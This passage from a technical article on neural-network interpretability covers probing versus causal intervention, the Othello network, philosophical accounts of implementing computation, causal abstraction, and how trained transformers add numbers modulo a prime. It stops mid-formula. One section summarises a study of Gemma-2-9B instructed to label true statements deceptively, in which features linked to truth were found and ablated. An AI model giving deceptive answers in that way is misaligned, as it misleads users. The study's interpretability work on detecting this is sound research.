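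Many later experiments delete only the first direction that the probe finds. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this can leave the information in place. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, but the layer still contains y in both cases.

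Jiang tested small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe almost always recovered the original accuracy. In one pretrained network, that deletion reduced task accuracy by only 0.02%, but repeating it until no linear probe worked destroyed almost all of the network's accuracy. The small initial drop therefore did not show that the network could do without the information. The probe also did best at a different layer from the one where deletion did the most damage. In the pretrained networks, the probe's best layer came several layers later.

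### Readable and influential features in language models

Recent experiments on larger models show a similar mismatch between what probes read and what affects the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, as it labelled factual statements "True" or "False" under instructions to answer deceptively. An existing probe could read from the model's activity whether a statement was true. The researchers split this activity into 16,384 features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent activity as a combination of a few features at a time. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each.

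Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would produce 0.6. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed the answer on 6%, and deleting random features did so on 1%.

This contrast arises partly because the researchers selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. It was smaller when they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, giving figures of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Part of the mismatch comes from ranking features by the probe's weights alone, since a feature with a large weight may rarely be active. When the researchers took activity into account, the features they selected for the probe reversed 17.6% of answers. The experiment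 therefore shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but it doesn't establish that the probe reads the wrong information.

In one test, 86 of the 90 reversals went from "True" to "False". The shared features evidently push the model towards answering "True", but this result doesn't show how the model judges a statement or combines that judgement with the instruction to deceive.

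A model can also fail to use information that it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model chose the wrong candidate answer. A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar failure on questions about which of two things causes the other. The model's activity encoded the causal direction, but its yes-or-no answers did not express it.

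Probes can also miss activity that affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. These positions may carry intermediate signals that later layers use to work out the total. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity no longer affected the answer.

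### The Othello network

The best-studied case is a network that learned to play Othello. In the game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict a legal next move. It never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising whole games can't explain this accuracy, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

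The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, but the best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%, so the best probe was not simply reconstructing the board from the list of moves.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe reported that one chosen disc had changed colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because information from before the edit could otherwise return. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting every illegal move included and every legal move missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages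 were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network could not have been recalling moves from similar games.

These results fit all three of Harding's conditions for representation. The activity carries information about the board, and the network uses that information to predict moves. After an edit, the activity misrepresents the game so far, and the network predicts moves that suit the edited board.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read up to 99.6% of squares correctly if it looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc,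 and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black when

m × t = 1

and white when the product is −1. A linear probe can read m directly, but no weighted sum of m and t gives their product, for the same reason that no weighted sum of two digits gives their XOR.

The linear code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the activity in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. The earlier experiments correctly showed that the network represents and uses the board, but they tested for a variable that matched how people describe the board better than how the network encodes it.

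### Many local rules or one procedure?

The edits suggest that the network works out the board from the moves, then the legal moves from the board. They do not reveal the rule for either step. A person would replay the game, updating the board after every move. The network can't do this in full because each update depends on the one before, and a game can last 60 moves while the network has only eight layers.

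In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and found evidence of many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result.

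The researchers found similar specialisation in the second step. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a particular move legal. For 75.2% of these, they found a neuron in one of three later layers that almost perfectly detects either the pattern or a small group of patterns that allow the same move. Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of independent local rules, but they could not rule out a compact procedure running alongside them.

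Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In one layer, the trees explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then silenced the neurons that the trees identified as detecting a particular pattern. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases, compared with 9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. Silencing the neurons therefore had some of the expected effect, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways of finding the move.

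Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network has other ways to identify legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Late in the game, the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded, and then refine the answer using the board.

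It is also debatable whether a collection of local rules differs from a general procedure. A reader commenting on the article by Lin and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine ran them all at once, an observer might see only unrelated rules. On this view, the distinction depends on whether a short description could generate all the rules. If the rule for A4, for example, has an exact counterpart for every row, column and diagonal, the network has many copies of one rule, but if the copies differ haphazardly, it has something closer to a table. Silencing a few neurons cannot distinguish these cases, because the damage would be local in both.

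The training data also affect how general the rules are. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe tests by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games. Two different openings can lead to the same board, but this network accepted a next move after one opening and rejected it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that a network can rely on memorised sequences even if the board can be decoded from it. However, the board was less decodable in that case, since Li and colleagues' best probe of their own championship network got 9.4% of squares wrong.

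In the network trained on random games, Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which kind of rule a move had broken. This is still information about the outcome of a computation, and several procedures for checking moves would produce it.

Editing the board has a similar limitation. It shows that the later layers depend on the board, provided that the edit acts through the network's normal route, but not how the network computed the board or how those layers use it. A network that replayed the game could, with enough layers, end up with the same code for the board as one that combined local rules. Both would respond to the edit in the same way, because it overwrites the result of either procedure. The later layers could also check each line of discs in turn or match the board against 1,036 patterns, and the edited board would lead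 to the same legal moves.

Changing a stored 47 to 57 makes both adding machines return an answer ten higher, and erasing the tens digit makes both fail. These experiments show that the digit matters, but not whether a machine adds by columns or looks up the answer in a table. To find that out, a researcher has to propose a quantity that only one of the procedures computes, such as the carry, and predict what changing it will do.

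## What it takes to implement an algorithm, and a causal test for it

To predict what changing a carry will do, a researcher needs a clear idea of what it means for a machine to carry. The simplest proposal is that a physical system runs a computation if one can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical states occur in the order the computation specifies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this "simple mapping account" goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. Putnam later argued that, on such an account, almost anything runs almost any computation.

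### Why a mapping is not enough

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings keep affecting it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. If a is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the machine's sequence. The same construction works for any finite-state machine that takes no input.

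John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He held that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", because one can read the same physical states in incompatible ways. If running an algorithm required only a mapping, there would be no fact about whether a machine adds column by column or looks up its answers.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping only describes what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. To run a computation, a system must also be such that if it were in state a, it would move to state b, however it had got into a. The rock fails this test, because slightly different weather could have sent it to a state other than b. The mapping also omits computational states that didn't come up during the seven minutes.

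Chalmers then showed that these conditions are still too weak. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the simple machine also has a memory that lists all its inputs so far, and a dial that can be set to different starting positions, one can map each possible list to the state the prime-testing machine would be in after receiving those inputs. Under this mapping the simple machine makes all the right transitions, even for inputs it never receives, so it counts as testing for primes, although the person who wrote the mapping did all the testing.

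He solved this by describing a computation's state as a set of components, each with its own value, and requiring a separate part of the physical system for each component. The parts must be able to vary independently and must affect one another as the computation specifies. The column machine satisfies this for the carry, which has its own cell. We can combine either value of the carry with any digits, and the machine will respond as the column algorithm specifies. The table machine has no separate part for the carry.

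Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend a similar distinction between interpreting a system and saying what it implements. They accept that a single sequence of states fits many computations, but argue that a computing device's whole space of possible sequences rules out many of those interpretations. For example, we call a voltage "1" by convention, but it opens a gate in the circuit whatever we call it.

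Some philosophers reject the appeal to what would have happened. Bishop does so in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that a brain isn't currently using would change what the brain would do in other circumstances, but it seems unlikely to change what the person is experiencing. This puzzle is a serious problem for theories that identify consciousness with computation. It matters less for explaining how a machine adds, because that explanation should also cover sums nobody has entered yet.

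### Whether computation needs representation

Another way to exclude rocks is to require that a computing system's states represent something. Jerry Fodor's slogan for this view was "no computation without representation". Gualtiero Piccinini disagrees. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process states according to rules that depend only on differences between the states, not on what the states refer to or are made of. If someone fed the column machine random digits that don't stand for anything, Piccinini would say that it was still computing, while Fodor's slogan implies that it wasn't.

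The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for doubting Fodor's view. The mathematical theory of computation, which inspired the idea that minds compute, does not seem to presuppose representation. It may also be impossible to say which uses of representations count as computing without already having another account of computation. Painting a picture produces a representation, but few people would call it a computation. Fodor's view is attractive mainly because it counts minds and computers as computing but excludes most other things.

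Geiger, Harding and Icard largely reverse Fodor's order. They assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meaning, and suggest that an intermediate state gets its meaning from its causal role between them. The column machine's carry cell would represent a carry because the units digits set it and the tens column uses it. An experimenter can therefore look for the causal structure first, then ask whether the intermediate states meet Harding's conditions for representation.

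Finding the causal structure requires knowing what counts as a part. Chalmers stipulated that each component should have its own physical region, though he noted alternatives. The philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly holds that different parts of the brain carry different contents and perform the steps of an algorithm by interacting. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, calls this view "algorithmic homuncularism" and argues that it is false of the prefrontal cortex.

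Burnston's main example is Mante and colleagues' experiment on monkeys, in which most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, rule and choice. Shea divides the system into one part that represents the rule and another that varies with both motion and colour. Burnston asks why motion and colour shouldn't count as two separate parts, or why motion, colour and the rule shouldn't all count as one. He doesn't think the recordings favour any of these divisions. Shea answers that lumping the rule together with the inputs would hide how the brain does the task, but Burnston thinks this shows only that the division is convenient. The parts can't be separated by time either, because at every moment the population's activity has a position on all four axes that the researchers identified.

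Burnston also describes a study of value-based choice by Hunt and colleagues. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire in proportion to the value of the option that the monkey chooses. Activity across the whole population also built up faster when the options were more valuable, and once the researchers accounted for this speed, the correlation disappeared. The value of the chosen option was decodable, but it may have been a by-product of how the population settled on a choice, rather than something these neurons computed at a particular stage.

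Burnston still believes that the brain has distinct representations. He counts two of them as distinct if the variables they represent affect the population's dynamics in different ways, and those effects help the animal do its task. This is a good objection to the idea that each quantity in an algorithm needs its own group of neurons. But each quantity could still have its own direction in the space of activity, and it might be possible to change activity along that direction without affecting the other quantities. Decoding can suggest such directions, but only an intervention can show whether they behave like the parts of an algorithm.

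### Causal abstraction

The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. It describes both the system and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each one's value from others. Any program can be written this way, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, and so can a neural network. An intervention replaces the rules for one or more variables, in the simplest case with fixed values, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

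In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, the algorithm correctly describes the system if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

- L is the detailed, low-level system, such as a neural network, and H is the high-level algorithm.
- i is an intervention on L, and Lᵢ is the system with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the values that all of a model's variables take when it runs.
- τ translates a state of the system into values of the algorithm's variables.
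- ω translates an intervention on the system into one on the algorithm, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm with the matching intervention in place.

On the left side, we intervene on the system, let it run, and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two results must agree for every intervention that ω covers. Together, τ and ω must also account for every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it.

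For example, setting the column machine's carry cell to 1 during 42 + 36 gives 88, as does setting the carry to 1 in the column algorithm. The results must also match for the other digits and for interventions on several cells at once. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that several competing definitions are versions of this requirement.

### A circuit that compares two pairs

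Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees can do this, but only with some help from symbols.

Their circuit for the task has four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄. Write same(x, y) for the function that is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. The circuit then computes

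B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)
C = same(B₁, B₂),

where C is the answer. If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, 1, then B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0.

A neural network can implement this without having a unit for B₁ or B₂. In a simplified version of their example, two hidden units compare the first pair:

h₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂) and h₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁).

Units h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the first pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair, and the network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. τ translates (h₁, h₂) = (0, 0) as B₁ = 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as B₁ = 0. On the inputs 0, 1, 1, 1, the network outputs no. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 0, it outputs yes, as the circuit does when we set B₁ to 1. Setting both units to 1 has no counterpart in the circuit because no input produces that state, so τ and ω leave it out.

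Now consider a variant that works out the answer early:

D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
D₂ = the answer, computed directly from all four inputs
C = D₂.

The variant always gives the same answer as the circuit. No variable stands for whether the second pair matches, but one can decode this from D₁ and D₂ together:

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | same(D₁, D₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
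| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column always equals B₂. If the four cases are equally common, neither D₁ nor D₂ alone predicts B₂ better than chance, and no weighted sum of the two gives it.

The variant doesn't use this information in any ordinary sense, because changing D₁, like changing the lamp on the table machine, has no effect on the answer. One can still translate the variant into the original circuit by setting B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂), but the matching interventions are peculiar. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, one has to set D₁ to 1 and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it indicates whether the second pair matches.

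Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the variant implements the circuit if translations like this one are allowed. But they doubt that saying a person compared two relations would be a good explanation of that person's success if they had really used the variant. A claim that a system runs an algorithm therefore always depends on which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if translations are unrestricted. Most experiments allow only linear translations, which would exclude the one used here.

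### Testing an algorithm by swapping activity

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the theory to trained networks using interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a *base* input and replaces part of its activity with the activity that the same part had on a *source* input. The algorithm implies what the network should then output. In the example of the two pairs, if the first pair matches in the source but not in the base, and the researcher copies over the activity that stands for B₁, the network should answer as though the base's first pair matched.

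The difficulty is knowing which part to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a network that should answer "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them.

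Suppose we guess that h₁ stores p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, which gives hidden activity of (−0.34, 0.94). The source input is p = 1, q = 1, which gives (0.60, 1.28). If the guess is right, copying h₁ from the source into the base should make the network answer "true". But the result is (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network answers "false".

The hidden layer has simply rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, using

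y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

then y₁ equals p and y₂ equals q. Copying y₁ from the source and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network answers "true" as predicted. The network had been storing p and q separately all along, but in directions that don't line up with its units.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. It has five steps:

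1. Propose an algorithm, and choose a layer of the trained network and the number of dimensions that each intermediate variable might occupy there.
2. Choose many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after each swap.
3. Rotate the layer's activity on both inputs, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
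4. Run the rest of the network, compare its output with the prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the errors. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

If R is the rotation, h_base and h_source are the layer's activity on the two inputs, and S is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, then the new activity is

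h′ = R⁻¹[(I − S)R h_base + S R h_source],

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate unchanged. The rotation and the choice of coordinates make up the alignment map, because they specify which features of the activity correspond to which variables. Some coordinates may correspond to none of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as a place for activity that is irrelevant to the task.

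The accuracy means little without a baseline. The network with inputs p and q has 16 combinations of base and source. Copying h₁ gives the predicted output in 15 of them, or 94%, although h₁ is not p. A swap that did nothing would score 75%, because most of the predicted answers are "false". Testing on new pairs is also important, because the rotation might fit chance patterns in the pairs used to find it. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for example, reports accuracy on pairs not used in the search.

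In the original method, the researcher had to try different numbers of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the number of dimensions part of the search and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. The network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object was a random list of numbers. The trained network had three hidden layers and made no errors, even on objects that weren't in its training data.

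They compared three proposals about its intermediate quantities: whether each pair matches, whether the first pair matches, and the identity of the first object. All three can be part of an algorithm that solves the task, so the network's answers could not distinguish them. For each one, the researchers searched for a rotation. They also tried matching the variables to groups of neighbouring units, and to the units closest to the directions that the rotation had found. These were the best accuracies in the first hidden layer, where chance is about 50%:

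| Proposed intermediate quantities | Rotation | Groups of neighbouring units | Units closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The rotation showed that the network computes whether each pair matches. A researcher looking only at individual units would have concluded that it does not. The 100% result came from a layer of 16 units, with eight dimensions for each pair, but one dimension for each pair was enough for 88%. The high score for the first pair alone is consistent with this, since a network that computes whether each pair matches also does so for the first.

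In the second and third layers, the best scores for the two relations were only 67% and 53%. The network may have combined the relations by then, in which case they could no longer be swapped separately.

These scores are weaker evidence because they are the best of three searches and were measured on the same data that the searches used. As a check, the researchers ran the method on untrained networks, which answered at chance. No rotation improved the score when the hidden layers were small, but accuracy rose when the layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had far more random structure to exploit. The trained network's layers had only 16 or 32 units, so the search probably didn't create the result by itself.

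A high score can also have more than one explanation. A part of the network that seems to store whether two objects match might instead store both objects, which the network compares later. Copying both objects from the source would then have the same effect as copying the relation between them. To test this, the researchers searched for a second rotation, within the part that stood for the first pair's relation, that would swap only the first object's identity. The best accuracy was 51%, so they concluded that the network had computed the relation and discarded the objects.

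The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, which the researchers tested on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a kind of car. Negating the sentences reverses the implication. The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence is negative. It reached 100% in BERT's ninth layer. But within the part that stood for the relation between the words, the researchers could swap the identity of a single word with up to 98% accuracy, so BERT had apparently kept both words there rather than the relation.

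### What swapping adds to removing information

Suppose a researcher deletes the direction from which they can decode whether the first pair matches, and the network's accuracy falls to 50%. This shows that the network needs something in that direction. But accuracy would also fall if the direction held the two objects themselves, since the network couldn't compare them without that information. Deletion tests only whether performance gets worse, which we would expect under many different algorithms.

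The swap tests whether each value of the variable has the effect the algorithm predicts. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), for which the right answer is "false". If the source is (D, D, E, F), copying the first pair's relation should change the answer to "true". If the source is (G, H, E, F), the answer should stay "false", even though every object in the source is different. An error in either case counts against the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that the same theory can also describe deletion, so swaps and deletion differ in how much the hypothesis predicts.

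The swap test is related to Chalmers's reply to Putnam through statements about what would happen under interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats having a causal structure as satisfying many such statements, and each swap checks one of them. With a rotation, the parts need not occupy separate physical regions, which answers much of Burnston's objection about space. His objection about time needs a different answer. Where activity feeds back on itself, as in the prefrontal cortex, researchers can treat the activity at each moment as a separate set of variables, but they still have to show that the algorithm's steps occur at those moments.

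The swap test also doesn't show how the network carries out each step. In the equality experiment, it shows that the first layer computes whether each pair matches, but not how the layer compares the two lists of numbers in a pair. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter kind of abstraction in which every rule of the algorithm, not just every variable, must correspond to a particular part of the system. They leave open how often ordinary examples of causal abstraction meet this standard.

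## How trained networks add numbers

Addition is useful for studying how a network gets from one quantity to the next, because there are several known ways to add and researchers can often check every possible input. The clearest results come from *modular addition*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12. Nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

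In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got the training pairs right, but it kept failing on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Memorised answers could not have produced the accuracy on unseen pairs, so the team looked for a procedure in the weights.

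### Adding angles

They found that the network places numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network's activity contains the point's two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

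The results are the coordinates of a + b. A total above 113 goes round the circle again, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder. It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. If k = 14, an answer eight places from the right one is 112/113 of a turn away, which gives it a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer eight places away would score 1.4.

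Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights. The network has 512 hidden units, and a matrix of weights turns their activity into scores for the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues could reproduce this matrix from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. The matrix therefore picks out ten weighted sums of the hidden units. For k = 14, one of these is approximately

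44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb),

which is very close to 44 times the right-hand side of the first identity. Across the ten sums, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains 93% to 98% of the variance. This is better evidence than a successful probe would be, because the weighted sums come from the network's own output weights and not from a researcher's fitting.

When the team also removed the five important frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, whereas removing the other 95% slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with the ones the team's formula predicts reduced the error on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

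These results strongly support the account of what the network computes before and after the hidden units. They are weaker evidence about how it forms the products in the identities, and other researchers soon found that a network with the same circles could add without multiplying.

### Two procedures on the same circles

In a transformer, *attention* controls how much the activity at one input position contributes to the activity at another. These contributions depend on the input, so attention can multiply one quantity by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both placed the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the first added angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this procedure the Clock. The second used a different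 procedure, which they called the Pizza.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms are both easy to follow modulo 12, with neighbouring numbers 30° apart on a single circle. To add 5 and 9, the Clock adds their angles, 150° and 270°, to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. It then doubles that angle to get 420°, or 60° again.

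| Sum | Angles | Clock: angles added | Pizza: average point | Pizza: angle doubled | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 60°, 60° | 120° | 60°, length 1 | 120° | 4 |
| 5 + 9 | 150°, 270° | 60° | 210°, length 0.5 | 60° | 2 |
| 11 + 3 | 330°, 90° | 60° | 30°, length 0.5 | 60° | 2 |
| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | 240° | length 0 | none | 8 |

In general, the average of the two points is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

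The part in brackets is a point at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front determines how far the average lies from the centre, and when it is negative, the average lies in the opposite direction. So 5 + 9 and 11 + 3 have averages on opposite sides of the circle, although both sums are 2. Doubling the angle of the average gives the same result for both pairs, because opposite directions differ by 180° and twice 180° is a full turn.

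A network can approximately double an angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 5 + 9, the simplest version gives 63° instead of 60°. The 3° error is too small to change the answer, because the numbers are 30° apart. Ordinary hidden units can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The constant-attention network used a more complicated version of the same approximation.

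The Pizza works poorly when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For 1 + 7, the average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. The averages for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish these three sums, although the Clock can compute the different answer to each.

This leads to a testable prediction about the scores. Under the Clock, the score for answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), so the right answer always gets the same score. Under the Pizza it is

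|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

so the right answer's score should fall as the two inputs get closer to being opposite. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, because 59 is odd, but some pairs come close.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by first checking whether the network gave the right answer similar scores for pairs with the same difference, a − b. They also compared the effects of slightly changing the coordinates of a and of b. These effects should be identical if the network uses only the average. Finally, they removed most of the information about the inputs and left only some of the circles.

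| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity between the effects of changing a and changing b | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores on a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The constant-attention network made no errors with all its circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

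In both networks, a probe of the inputs would have found circles and a probe for the sum would have succeeded. The researchers told the procedures apart by working out which inputs one of them should fail on, then removing the extra circles that hid those failures.

The procedure also varied gradually with the network's design. When Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, networks with more ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, though wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' criterion for using circles, which means many trained networks add modulo 59 in some other way.

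### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, but they mean different things by this.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures follow a common template related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a modular sum into smaller ones. To add 5 and 9 modulo 12, for example, one can add them modulo 3, which gives 2 + 0 = 2, and modulo 4, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and by 4.

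A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem can't split it. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar but approximate. Each hidden unit responds to a group of sums that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that belongs to the active groups on every circle. In the first layer of hidden units, they found that the input to each unit was close to

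cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

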